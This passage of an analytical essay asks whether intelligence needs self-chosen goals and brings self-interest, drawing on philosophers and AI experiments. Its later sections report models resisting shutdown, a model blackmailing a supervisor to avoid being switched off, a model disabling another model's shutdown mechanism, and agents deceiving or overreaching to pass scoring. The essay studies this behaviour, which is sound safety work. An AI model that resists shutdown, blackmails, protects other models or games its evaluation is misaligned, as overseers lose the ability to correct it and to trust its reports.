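Other people who use "intelligence" to mean skill may still take it to imply good judgement. Suppose a company tells a hospital that its system is more intelligent than the doctors and should therefore decide who gets a kidney. On the skill definition, the company has said only that the system is better at reaching whatever goal somebody gave it. The hospital still has to ask what that goal is and whether it is fair to the patients. If the managers hand over the decision because they think of intelligent people as having good judgement, they are assuming something about the system that the skill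 definition doesn't support. An exact formula like Legg and Hutter's would not prevent this mistake, and might make it easier to make by giving the system an impressive score.

Stevenson also distinguished disagreements in belief from disagreements in attitude. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, a union and a company argue about wages. They may settle any disagreement in belief, such as over the cost of living or the company's profits, and could still disagree in attitude, because the union wants higher wages and the company doesn't. Smith's quarrel with AI enthusiasts is partly a disagreement in attitude. A new definition of "intelligent" might change somebody's attitude to the machine without giving them a reason to change it. Philosophers have argued directly about such reasons.

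### Petersen's willing servants

Petersen defends making robots who have intelligence comparable to ours and are designed to want to do work that people find unpleasant. He doesn't defend altering the desires of someone who already exists. He accepts that a robot might reason its way out of its desire to serve, though this would be as hard for it as giving up food or sex is for a person. He says that forcing such a robot to keep serving would be slavery.

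Petersen starts with retrievers, which love fetching because people bred them to. If a retriever became far more intelligent and kept the same desire, it would be more resourceful about fetching, and he sees nothing obviously wrong with letting it fetch. He then imagines a robot that enjoys the smell of clean laundry as much as people enjoy sex. He takes intelligence to be something like adaptability in pursuit of goals, whatever those goals are, so he sees no contradiction in a brilliant robot whose main desire is clean laundry.

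The usual objection is that if this were permissible, it would also be permissible to engineer humans who want to do menial work, like the Deltas in *Brave New World*. Petersen agrees that this seems repulsive, but he argues that the main ethical theories either fail to explain why it is wrong or explain it in a way that doesn't apply to robots. A follower of Aristotle can say that humans have a natural function and that engineering them away from it harms them. A robot's only function is the one its designers give it, so on this view it flourishes by doing laundry. Such a robot would be rather like the natural slave that Aristotle could not find, except that it could deliberate. For a follower of Kant, if the robot is autonomous, respecting its ends means letting it do the laundry, and if it isn't, we no more wrong it by using it than we wrong a washing machine.

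Petersen thinks the strongest objection is that a life spent doing laundry is poor compared with one of friendship and philosophy. He answers that this particular robot would otherwise not exist, so making it adds a contented life to the world without taking a better one from anybody. He argues that if adding a life of simple pleasures made the world worse, the birth of every dolphin would too. He admits that this leads into population ethics, where every known answer has consequences that are hard to accept.

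Petersen's survey shows that it is hard to explain why making Deltas is wrong. That difficulty matters less if we are more certain that it is wrong than we are of any theory of why, just as people knew cruelty was wrong long before anyone had a theory of it. Petersen himself recommends caution, because intelligent people once thought they had good reasons for human slavery, and anyone who could build such robots would have a strong incentive to find excuses.

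### Klara's self-respect

Schwitzgebel (2025) rejects Petersen's conclusion in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*. His main example is Klara, the "Artificial Friend" who narrates Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. She belongs to a girl called Josie. Klara is perceptive, with humanlike intelligence and emotions, but she wants only what is good for Josie and would gladly die to make Josie's life a little better. She ends up in a junkyard, thinking contentedly about her years of service.

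Schwitzgebel calls the creation of someone like Klara an atrocity, though a beautiful and pleasant one. Her makers gave her the cognitive capacity to value herself as an equal but not the emotional capacity. She lacks self-respect, by which he means recognition of her own moral worth. Self-respect differs from self-regard. A courtier who grovels to stay alive has plenty of self-regard but little self-respect, while a soldier who dies to save a child may have a great deal of both.

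Schwitzgebel supports this by comparing respect for oneself with respect for others. We think it matters that people recognise the moral worth of others, and it would be odd to make an exception only for oneself. Suppose you see a train full of passengers in a mirror and then realise that one of them is you. It would be strange to conclude that this passenger alone deserves no respect.

Petersen had compared robot servants to people who are happy to wash dishes, so Schwitzgebel then describes Cam, a man of sixty who has cleared up after students in his university's cafeteria since graduating in the 1980s. Cam likes the work, reads in the evenings and rides his motorcycle through the desert at weekends. He doesn't lack self-respect, and neither would a robot that chose the same life for similar reasons. But such a robot would quit if conditions got bad enough, and it wouldn't give up its motorcycle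 just because somebody else wanted it. So it would not be safe, in Schwitzgebel's sense of never acting against human interests, or aligned, in the sense of having goals that match ours.

He argues that any AI with humanlike moral standing should be able to reject its designers' values and rebel against oppression, and that a safe and aligned AI can't. He allows exceptions, for example if only such an AI could save humanity. He accepts that classical utilitarians will probably not be convinced, since a world full of delighted servants contains a lot of pleasure and very little suffering. But he thinks people with egalitarian and liberal inclinations should find that world revolting and should change any ethical theory that permits it.

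### Bales on borrowed desires

Bales (2024) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that creating willing servants would impair their autonomy, or self-government, even in the hardest case for his argument that he can construct. The servants he imagines are about as cognitively sophisticated as humans, enjoy serving, never have to do anything immoral, could leave whenever they liked, and have wanted to serve since they came into existence.

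One reason is that the servant's desires are derivative. It wants to vacuum because a human wants a clean room, and to cook because a human wants to eat. Bales compares it to a wife in an example from the philosopher Thomas Hill. She buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites only the guests he wants, but she has at least some wishes that don't depend on his, whereas the servant has none. This complaint doesn't apply to Petersen's robot, which wants clean laundry whether or not anyone else does.

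Bales's other objection, about how the servant came to have its desires, applies to both. All desires have outside causes, and he doesn't think this alone impairs anyone's autonomy. He thinks autonomy is impaired when the cause is an agent who marks someone out as subordinate. He also responds to Petersen's example of retrievers by pointing out that Labradors have many desires unrelated to us, and often want to fetch long after their owners have had enough.

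Bales also considers the reply that the servant can't complain, because it would not otherwise exist. He cites a case from Gregory Kavka in which a couple have a child only in order to sell it into slavery. That seems wrong even if the child's life is better than no life. The case shows that creating someone with a life worth living can still be wrong, but not that making a willing servant is equally wrong. The child will presumably grow up wanting to be free, whereas the servant's makers frustrate none of its wishes.

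### A moral objection to an intelligent servant

All three philosophers assume that a willing servant could be highly intelligent, and Schwitzgebel clearly thinks that creating one could still be wrong. In his paper with Chilson he counts machines with imposed goals as intelligent, and here he condemns making a person like Klara. It would be strange to conclude that Klara is unintelligent because it is wrong to make her. Part of what disturbs him is that she is intelligent enough to understand her own worth.

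The novel's premise that Klara exists is not evidence that anyone could build her. If Deutsch is right that a mind must be able to revise its goals to be widely capable, a Klara who could only ever want Josie's good would be less capable than she is in the novel. The moral objection would still apply to any attempt to make her, and to less capable servants with moral standing.

Denying that servants are intelligent could weaken the moral objection to servitude. Bales excuses people who breed labradors partly because dogs are less cognitively sophisticated than humans, and Aristotle excused slavery by claiming that slaves could not deliberate. But intelligence may not be enough to make servitude wrong. If moral standing requires consciousness, Schwitzgebel would accept a very clever machine that was safe and aligned but not conscious.

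Smith therefore needs to defend his moral complaint with something other than his definition. If he thinks the machine is a victim, he needs to show that it has moral standing. If he thinks it is mindless, he could argue that owning it is bad for the owner, as Kant thought that cruelty to animals makes people hard towards one another. Petersen doubts that owning a laundry robot would have this effect, since its body might be little more than a large bin.

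## Whether wide ability needs self-chosen goals: the evidence

Deutsch doubts that anyone could make a brilliant servant, though philosophers who object to making one assume it is possible. He thinks a program that cannot change its objective cannot reach some of the ideas it may need. We can test this, because it implies that machines working on assigned goals should either stay narrow or do well only where somebody has already defined success, and fail where they have to find the objective themselves. Bostrom and Armstrong can also expect failures, but they would blame a lack of skill and expect the failures to become rarer as machines improve, even if nobody ever lets a machine choose its final goals.

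High scores alone don't count against Deutsch. Deutsch and Siskin list "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI" among the points of his talk, and most tests tell the machine what to aim for. It is more informative to see what happens when people leave more of the objective open. A mathematician can hand a machine a finished conjecture, a research group can hand it a question without saying what a good answer would look like, and a company could let it decide what to study. (Today's models got their final goals, if they have any, from training and from users, so they can stand in for the machine with assigned goals.)

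### Problems that people have already stated

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. The technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected version. But the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers, so a defender of Deutsch can say that Astra only solved problems that people had already solved.

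That reply doesn't work for a newer test. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty. He included a problem only if a human who solved it would deserve a paper in a high-level journal (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). The AI has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof. It gets one attempt, with a $300 budget, 72 hours of working time and no internet access.

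Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures, disproving one with a counterexample for $218 and proving another for $247. The four other models that Epoch AI tested solved none. Epoch then made less systematic attempts with larger budgets, which brought Astra's total to five and the bill to over $220,000. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI, people and machines had solved 17 of the conjectures, many of them in a single release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI.

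Mathematicians with goals of their own had not solved any of the 68 problems before the test began. Astra solved two, and its 66 failures are no sign that it needed such goals, so they don't support Deutsch. Some of the failures may not be mathematical, because writing a proof in Lean adds a great deal of work. An earlier OpenAI proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines of code in Lean.

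The successes are more informative, because the machine found something no person had found even though somebody had fixed its objective. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier solution that drew on a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and related techniques solved other important problems within days. A fixed objective did not prevent that idea, though it may put others out of reach.

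OpenAI announced in August 2026 that Astra had made ten mathematical advances. People still played an important part in these results, because they picked the problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi comments that asking the right question is often the only barrier to a result, and that once that question is asked, other models could produce at least one of the ten. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* adds that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success and had not disclosed how many. The ten advances therefore show what Astra can do, but not how often it succeeds.

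Deutsch can also reply that mathematics is the easiest case for his opponents, because a checker can verify a proof, whereas he thinks no test can certify an explanation. Answering that objection requires giving a machine a question that has no such checker.

### An open question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues did this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), using two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. For each paper, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 model received the central question but not the paper itself. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments,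 and had to write a paper worthy of a top conference. One or more of the researchers who had spent months on the same question then graded the result.

The agent's paper on personas scored 2 and its paper on tables scored 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents could do many kinds of work. They surveyed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and used email to collect reviews of their drafts. Their first hypotheses resembled those the human authors had started with, but their later decisions were much worse. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, on the basis of small experiments. It had about 110 hours left, but instead of starting again, it wrote a paper arguing that no detector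 of the kind it had looked for could exist, which the author who graded it called "a huge leap".

The agents also had AI reviewers, which caught many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

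Kirgis and colleagues repeated the task about tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether the software around the first model had caused the problems. The new agent found a dataset in which the change had really happened, whereas the earlier agents had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. But its experiments were again too small, and it contributed nothing new. It also had the opposite budget problem, spending all its money in just over two days.

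This is fairly close to what Deutsch's view predicts. The agents handled nearly everything that had a clear test, such as whether a program runs, but failed to work out what would make a good answer. Still, the study covers only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own answers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They have published material from the runs so that others can check their interpretation.

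### Deciding what to study

No company has let a machine run its research programme. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. In mid-August, agents in the research organisation contributed 3.1 working days of effort for every day of human labour. Their success rate generally rose between January and July, but people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

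All these figures are self-reported, and an AI classifier labeled which tasks had succeeded. Even so, they are evidence that systems working on other people's priorities can do a lot of useful research.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of it. That could mean that the agents are bad at planning, that researchers like to do the planning themselves, or that the company wants people in charge. OpenAI also measured output by the amount of text, which gives planning little weight, since a decision to drop a project takes one sentence while the project's code may run to thousands of lines.

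Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the company's research that had been measured. This is also a company's report about its own product. The finding fits Deutsch's view, but a machine that works under supervision might be able to work without it.

An earlier essay, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, shows how quickly machines have improved at tasks with a clear test. In 2024, AI systems could reproduce the results of published papers from the original code and data about 20% of the time, and fifteen months later they had nearly saturated the benchmark. Anthropic also compared models with people on a task that depends more directly on judgement, choosing the next step in a research session. According to a summary of the essay by gentic.news, the best model's choice beat the person's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the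 time in April 2026. People were still better at choosing which problems matter and at recognising dead ends, and the agents in the NeurIPS experiment had roughly these weaknesses.

If those percentages are right, one kind of research judgement improved considerably in five months, presumably without anyone giving the models final goals of their own, which is what Bostrom's side would expect.

### Missing goals or missing judgement?

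Several details of the NeurIPS experiment suggest that the agents had poor judgement. They didn't need a different final goal to do better, because they had been told to produce a strong paper on the assigned question, and the human authors had shown that the question could lead to one. An agent that wants to write the best paper it can, for whatever reason, is pursuing that goal badly if it stops with money and time left while its own reviewer is still rejecting the draft.

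The agent that studied tables did change its objective, from building a detector to arguing that no such detector could exist. It was free enough to choose a new goal, but it chose badly. Skill also made some difference. In trial runs with the model's reasoning switched off, the agents had the same goal but skimmed the literature and wrote much worse. With more reasoning, their reading and writing improved, but they still gave up on good ideas too early.

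Deutsch's side could answer that this kind of judgement comes from caring about the question. Somebody who wanted to know whether such a detector was possible would have been bothered by the thin evidence, much as Haugeland's scientist cares whether theory and observation agree. That may be true of people, but it's an argument for caring about the answer. People often come to care about questions that others gave them, as doctoral students often do with topics their supervisors picked.

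Kirgis and colleagues disagree about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, others poor judgement or a tendency to stick to an early belief. Reading the logs more closely probably won't settle this, because a system could give up early for lack of either a goal or judgement.

An experiment could separate them. Researchers would give one copy of a model a broad field and let it choose its own question. They would then assign the same question to a second copy, along with the first copy's notes, so that it started with the same knowledge. A third copy would get the question and the notes too, and also a human supervisor who may say only "this approach has failed, start again". All three would have equal budgets, and specialists would grade the papers without knowing which copy wrote which. With many questions, the average grades might come out like one of these invented columns:

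| Copy of the model | If choosing the question matters | If judgement was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses its own question | 4 out of 6 | 2 out of 6 |
| Gets the same question as an assignment | 2 out of 6 | 2 out of 6 |
| Gets the assignment and a supervisor | 2 out of 6 | 4 out of 6 |

The second copy needs the same question because a model that chooses its own might choose an easy one. Without this control, the better grades that resulted would look like a benefit of free choice.

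Even this design would not fully test Deutsch's claim, because the first copy chooses its question in order to write a good paper, which is still an assigned final goal. To test final goals, researchers would have to let a copy give up writing papers if it preferred to do something else. They could then compare only the copies that kept writing papers, and those might be the ones that happened to like research.

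### Broad goals that somebody else supplied

In Jebari and Lundborg's account of where new goals come from, general *agency* (acting in many contexts) depends on how much a goal covers, not on who chose it. They say an agent desires something if it is disposed to take whatever actions it believes are likely to bring that thing about, whether or not the desire involves any feeling. A desire is "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in diverse situations.

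A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive. If the rabbit believes there is salad nearby, its hunger gives it a new desire to eat the salad, and tomorrow the same hunger may lead it somewhere else. AlphaZero desires only to arrange the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. This can produce a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but no desire about the world beyond the board. If AlphaZero had the broader desire to win chess matches, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

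Jebari and Lundborg conclude that AlphaZero could never become a general agent just by getting better at chess. Their argument depends on a difference between beliefs and desires. Looking out of the window can show you that you are wrong to believe it is raining, but it won't make you want rain unless you already want something connected with it, such as a green lawn. New desires therefore have to come from desires the agent already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection. A desire that is only about chess pieces cannot give rise to a broader one.

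This supports part of what Deutsch says about chess programs, that a goal which makes sense only in chess confines the program to chess. But the remedy differs from his, because on this account a programmer can supply a broader goal. Jebari and Lundborg imagine a machine called Iron Ore AI, whose makers have given it the goal of producing pig iron from iron ore. They compare it to a dog, a very general agent limited only by its low intelligence. Iron Ore AI would be general even though it didn't choose its goal.

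Their argument also counts against the view that wide ability requires *self-chosen* final goals. If every new desire comes from an older one or from outside, nobody's goals are entirely self-chosen, yet people have wide ability. At most, wide ability could require being able to revise one's goals in light of other goals, and a machine with a broad enough assigned goal could do much of that.

The argument's weak point is its assumption about what counts as part of the agent. A neural network wants nothing before training and may behave as though it wants something afterwards. Jebari and Lundborg can call training an outside influence, but if we count it as part of the machine, a machine that lacked general agency may have acquired it from within, which they say cannot happen.

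Language models also show that an objective that sounds as narrow as winning at chess can lead to wide ability. They learn to predict the next fragment of texts on everything from contract law to plumbing, and a program that gets good at this picks up a lot about both subjects. Jebari and Lundborg distinguish ability from agency, and count AlphaZero as superintelligent about chess without calling it a general agent. On that distinction, wide ability may need even less than a broad goal. A broad goal is also not enough to produce wide ability, since the agents failed at the broad goal of writing a good research paper.

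### The test that Deutsch accepted

On 24 September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a test to Deutsch in a public conversation. He asked Deutsch to imagine that GPT-8, a future language model, had worked out quantum gravity, the theory physicists seek to reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics. GPT-8 could also tell the story of how it did so, including the problems it was thinking about and "why it decided to work on that" (Windows Central, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*). Altman asked whether this would make it an AGI, and Deutsch answered, "I think it would, yes" (SlashGear, *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*).

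Windows Central objects that a machine could solve quantum gravity without being good at much else. That is a reasonable objection to a test of wide ability, but Deutsch accepts the test because he is looking for something other than a list of skills. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and that human thinking is primarily about "choosing motivations".

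No machine could prove Deutsch's definition wrong, because he could always refuse to call a machine an AGI if it couldn't change its goals. By accepting the test, he also committed himself to the claim that any machine that passes it can change its goals, and that claim could be false. Suppose that GPT-8 passes, and its builders then show that it could never have changed its final goal. Deutsch would have to give up either the test or the requirement that an AGI can change its goals.

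GPT-8 might also pass only half of the test, by solving quantum gravity because physicists told it to. Its honest answer to "Why did you work on that?" would then be "Because you asked me to", and Deutsch could say that it had failed. But it would have found one of the deepest explanations in physics while working on an assigned problem, so it would be hard to keep claiming that assigned objectives prevent machines from finding such explanations.

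The part of the test about reasons has its own problem, because a reported reason may not be the real one. Language models learn from human writing, including many scientists' accounts of how they came to their problems. A model could say convincingly that a contradiction had always troubled it without having chosen anything. People do something similar when they take the only job on offer and later describe the career as a choice.

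Researchers can check such a story in ways that a listener cannot. They can read the model's instructions to see whether somebody suggested the problem. They can start a hundred copies without any suggestion and count how many take up quantum gravity. If the model says it was drawn by the conflict between two theories, they can give other copies a choice of fields, vary which field, if any, contains such a conflict, and see whether the copies choose that field. They can also compare the story with the record of what happened. In the NeurIPS experiment, the agents' papers presented weak negative results as real findings, while the logs showed how quickly the agents had abandoned their better ideas.

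Suppose GPT-8 passes all these checks. OpenAI might still have told it to work on whatever would do most to advance physics. GPT-8 could then have compared fifty problems, picked quantum gravity because so much else depends on it, and later given a true account of why. The choice and the account would be its own, but solving quantum gravity would be an instrumental goal. Its final goal, to advance physics, would have come from OpenAI. Deutsch might say that this is not what he means by choosing motivations, but the test he agreed to requires only that the machine explain why it decided to work on that problem, and GPT-8 could do that.

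## Whether goals bring self-interest with them: the evidence

A GPT-8 whose only final goal was to advance physics would have a reason to object to being switched off, even if it didn't care about itself, because it can't do physics while it is off. If the same is true of most goals, even a perfect servant might resist being switched off. Smith's prediction of machines that guard their own plugs could then partly come true, whatever the word "intelligent" means.

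### Staying on to finish the job

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that all advanced AI systems are likely to have certain "basic drives", including one to survive, unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom agrees with the idea but dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge like hunger. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with most of what they want, and nobody calls this a drive. Survival could likewise be instrumental for a machine, because an agent whose goal extends into the future can often do more to achieve it if it still exists later.

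What a machine preserves in order to achieve its goals need not be much like a self. Software can copy itself, so Bostrom thinks a machine may have little reason to preserve any particular copy as long as something with the same goals carries on. Human self-interest is different, since most people would not be reassured to hear that a twin with the same goals was going to replace them.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses a result, proved by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, about when an agent would interfere with its own off switch. Suppose a delivery robot expects to deliver 100 parcels this week if it stays on, and 40 if somebody switches it off on Wednesday. If it leaves the switch alone, there is a 50% chance that somebody will use it, so the robot can expect to deliver 70 parcels. Disabling the switch would cut that chance to 10% and raise the expected number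 to 94. A robot that cares only about delivering parcels will therefore disable the switch, even though its goal came from its owner and it places no value on itself. For the same reason, it would press the switch itself if a faster robot were waiting to take over.

Thornley assumes that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the switch, but an obedient robot would also care whether it had tampered. Thorstad describes his dog picking up something disgusting on a walk, then dropping it when he asks. He explains this by distinguishing what the dog prefers in general from what it prefers under a condition, such as its owner having asked. A robot could likewise prefer to go on delivering parcels, but prefer to stop when told to. An assigned goal can therefore give a servant a reason to resist, but obedience can stop it from acting on that reason.

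Thorstad also points out that an agent may have several final goals. If the robot's goals are to deliver parcels and to respect people's wishes, staying switched on might help with the first and hurt the second. We can't predict what it will do without knowing how much weight it gives each goal.

### How general is the argument?

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, doubts that most possible goals give an agent a reason to protect itself. He first distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he probably won't try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, survival could be useful to a machine and still not be worth the downsides of securing it. Some people reply that the downsides would be tiny for a superintelligence. But a downside is something an agent doesn't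 want, Gallow says, so this reply already assumes something about what the machine wants.

He then imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and supposes that we know nothing about her desires. He treats them as a random draw from all possible desires, with no bias towards any particular outcome. Given any two acts, such as staying on and shutting down, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one.

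This is because, for every set of desires that favours the futures in which Sia survives, an equally probable set favours those in which Sia doesn't. The claim seems wrong if we think only of goals such as making paperclips or curing malaria, which somebody has to stay around to achieve.

Gallow does find three biases when Sia has more options or makes several choices in a row. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her present desires, and acts that lead to further choices. As an example of the third, suppose somebody offers her ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, there is a nine in ten chance that she will wait on the first day.

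Gallow shows that this last bias can work against self-preservation, even though a dead agent has no further choices. In one example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game and keeps her alive, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Because playing leads to more choices, a Sia with random desires will probably choose to play.

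He thinks the bias towards preserving desires is the most plausible part of Bostrom's view. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even that in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that an instrumentally rational agent doesn't have to preserve its goals.

Gallow's result is a good reason to reject the claim that intelligence by itself makes self-protection likely. It is less reassuring about the machines people build, because developers train them to finish tasks rather than giving them goals at random, and most tasks go better if the machine stays on until the end. Gallow accepts that a machine trained for a task is arguably more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary. He leaves this out of his calculations, but concludes that finding out what future systems will want requires careful empirical work.

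### An agent that would rather die

Some agents have a definite goal, reason as well as possible and still prefer death. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied how AIXI, a theoretical reward-maximising agent, and some related agents would behave if they could die. The probabilities in AIXI's model of its surroundings can add up to less than 1. For example, the model might give a 60% chance of seeing a green light after some action, a 30% chance of seeing a red one, and nothing else. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 10% as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it never perceives anything again. They prove that a reward-maximising agent will treat death exactly like entering a state where the reward is 0 for ever.

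Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.5 at every step for as long as it lives, and has a discount factor of 0.9, so that each reward counts for 90% as much as the one before. To the agent, living is worth

0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5

Death is worth 0, so the agent preserves itself. Now subtract 1 from every reward. The agent gets −0.5 at every step, and living is worth

−0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = −5

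Death is still worth 0, because a dead agent gets no rewards to subtract from. The agent now prefers death, and will take any action that is certain to kill it at once. (Martin and colleagues scale their totals differently, which would turn 5 into 0.5 and −5 into −0.5, but the signs are the same.)

Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does, just as taking ten marks off every exam doesn't change who came first. It wouldn't here either if death were an ordinary state whose reward fell along with the others. Death would then bring −1 at every step, for a total of −10, and living, with a total of −5, would still be better.

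Martin and colleagues prove both results for an agent that already knows how its environment works. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids certain death whenever it has an alternative worth more than zero. If rewards are always negative, it seeks death. Subtracting from the rewards doesn't change the agent's knowledge or its ability to plan, so high intelligence, in the sense of skill at getting reward, doesn't imply self-regard.

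The agent that stays alive doesn't have self-regard either, because it values living only for the reward. Legg and Hutter's measure uses rewards between 0 and 1. Someone who looked only at agents with such rewards would see the best ones avoiding certain death, and might attribute this to their intelligence, when the reward scale causes it.

AIXI itself has to learn about its environment, and it can never learn from its own death. Each time it survives a risk, it becomes more confident that the environment is safe. But if it has always stayed away from a cliff, it may go on believing that jumping off would kill it.

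Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that a machine would destroy itself once it became competent enough. They admit that a suicidal machine would be dangerous too. They also warn that their agents are uncomputable and that real agents may behave differently, so we need experiments to find out what language models do.

### The shutdown experiments

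In 2025 Palisade Research, an American organisation that studies the risks of AI, put language models in a position rather like the delivery robot's. Thorstad describes the study, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. Thirteen leading models had to solve a list of maths problems, running a small program to get each new one. Partway through, they learned that running the program again would shut them down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

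Thorstad doesn't find this surprising. The models had instructions to complete a task, and nothing indicated that the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He finds it more surprising that telling them to allow the shutdown didn't always work. With that instruction, GPT-5 resisted 0% of the time and o3 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. When the instruction added that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 resisted 67% of the time. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over any other instruction.

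A team at Google DeepMind then tried clearer instructions on three leading models. Thorstad reports that when the team told the models they could allow the shutdown by asking for the next task as before, the resistance disappeared completely. This suggests that much of the behaviour came from ambiguous instructions. The models had to solve the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would stop them from doing so, and it wasn't clear which mattered more. They may have resisted in order to finish the problems, without valuing their own survival.

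The resistance also disappeared when the team told the models that the shutdown would wipe them and that a more capable system would replace them. A model that strongly valued its own survival should have resisted more in that case. Palisade's results seem to point the other way. *Advanced AI models show "survival-like" behaviours, researchers warn*, published by TRT World, reports that Palisade's models resisted more often when they read "you will never run again". But a model that cares only about its task should also resist more after reading this, because it can't finish its maths problems if it never runs again.

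Ambiguity explains Grok 4's behaviour less well, since the model resisted in two thirds of runs after a fairly clear instruction. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) mentions the Palisade researchers' suggestion that training may be partly responsible, especially reinforcement learning on maths and coding. A model rewarded for getting the answer may learn to get round obstacles, possibly including a shutdown script, without any thought of survival. Thorstad adds that this was a single study of one harmless task, and that the results for the other twelve models might well count as evidence against widespread resistance.

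Anthropic's blackmail experiment is harder to explain by ambiguity. In Thorstad's account, Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, a forum post that compares this work with DeepMind's, notes that the threat of replacement alone sometimes led to blackmail and explicit safety warnings didn't reliably prevent it.

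This is the best evidence for self-regard in these experiments, but it is still weak. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that the models sometimes reasoned about their value to the organisation rather than their own interests. The scenario also left harmful action as the only way to protect their goals, so some models may have treated it as a puzzle with one solution. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that scheming and sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing when prompts didn't stress the importance of the goal. The team says businesses almost never use such emphasis in their prompts.

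### Protecting another model

Fortune also describes experiments in which researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz gave models the chance to protect *another* model from shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a history of good relations with the other model. One of the researchers, Song, told Fortune that the prompts had not stressed the importance of any task or goal.

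Self-regard can't easily explain this result, because the model that acted was not the one facing shutdown. It is also unclear how saving the other model helped it finish a task of its own. Imitation is a more plausible explanation. In the writing that models learn from, people who get on well often protect each other and are praised for it. If models can pick up loyalty this way, they may also have picked up the fear of death that is common in stories about robots. A model could then act as if it were fighting to survive in a test that resembled such a story, whether or not it wanted anything for itself.

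### What agents do outside such tests

According to the *June 2026 progress report* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have done so. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios where an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. In August 2026, METR found that agents which had overstepped their task seemed mainly to want to understand how they were being scored, as noze reports in *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

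An agent can therefore do serious damage in pursuit of a good score without any interest in staying alive. This means that machines without self-regard aren't necessarily safe, but it doesn't support Smith's picture of a machine rebelling on its own behalf. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has called for independent investigations of the most serious incidents to find out what "motives" lay behind the misbehaviour and how training and working conditions produced them.

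### Telling the motives apart

A model that disables its off switch may have misread its instructions, or it may be protecting its task or itself. The three explanations predict different things if researchers change the situation:

| Change to the test | Misread instructions | Instrumental self-protection | Self-regard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user says clearly that shutdown comes first | Complies | Resists if the task matters more to it than the user's wishes | Resists if its survival matters more to it than the user's wishes |
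| Another system will finish the task equally well | May resist | Complies | Resists |
| The task is already finished | Complies | Complies | Resists |

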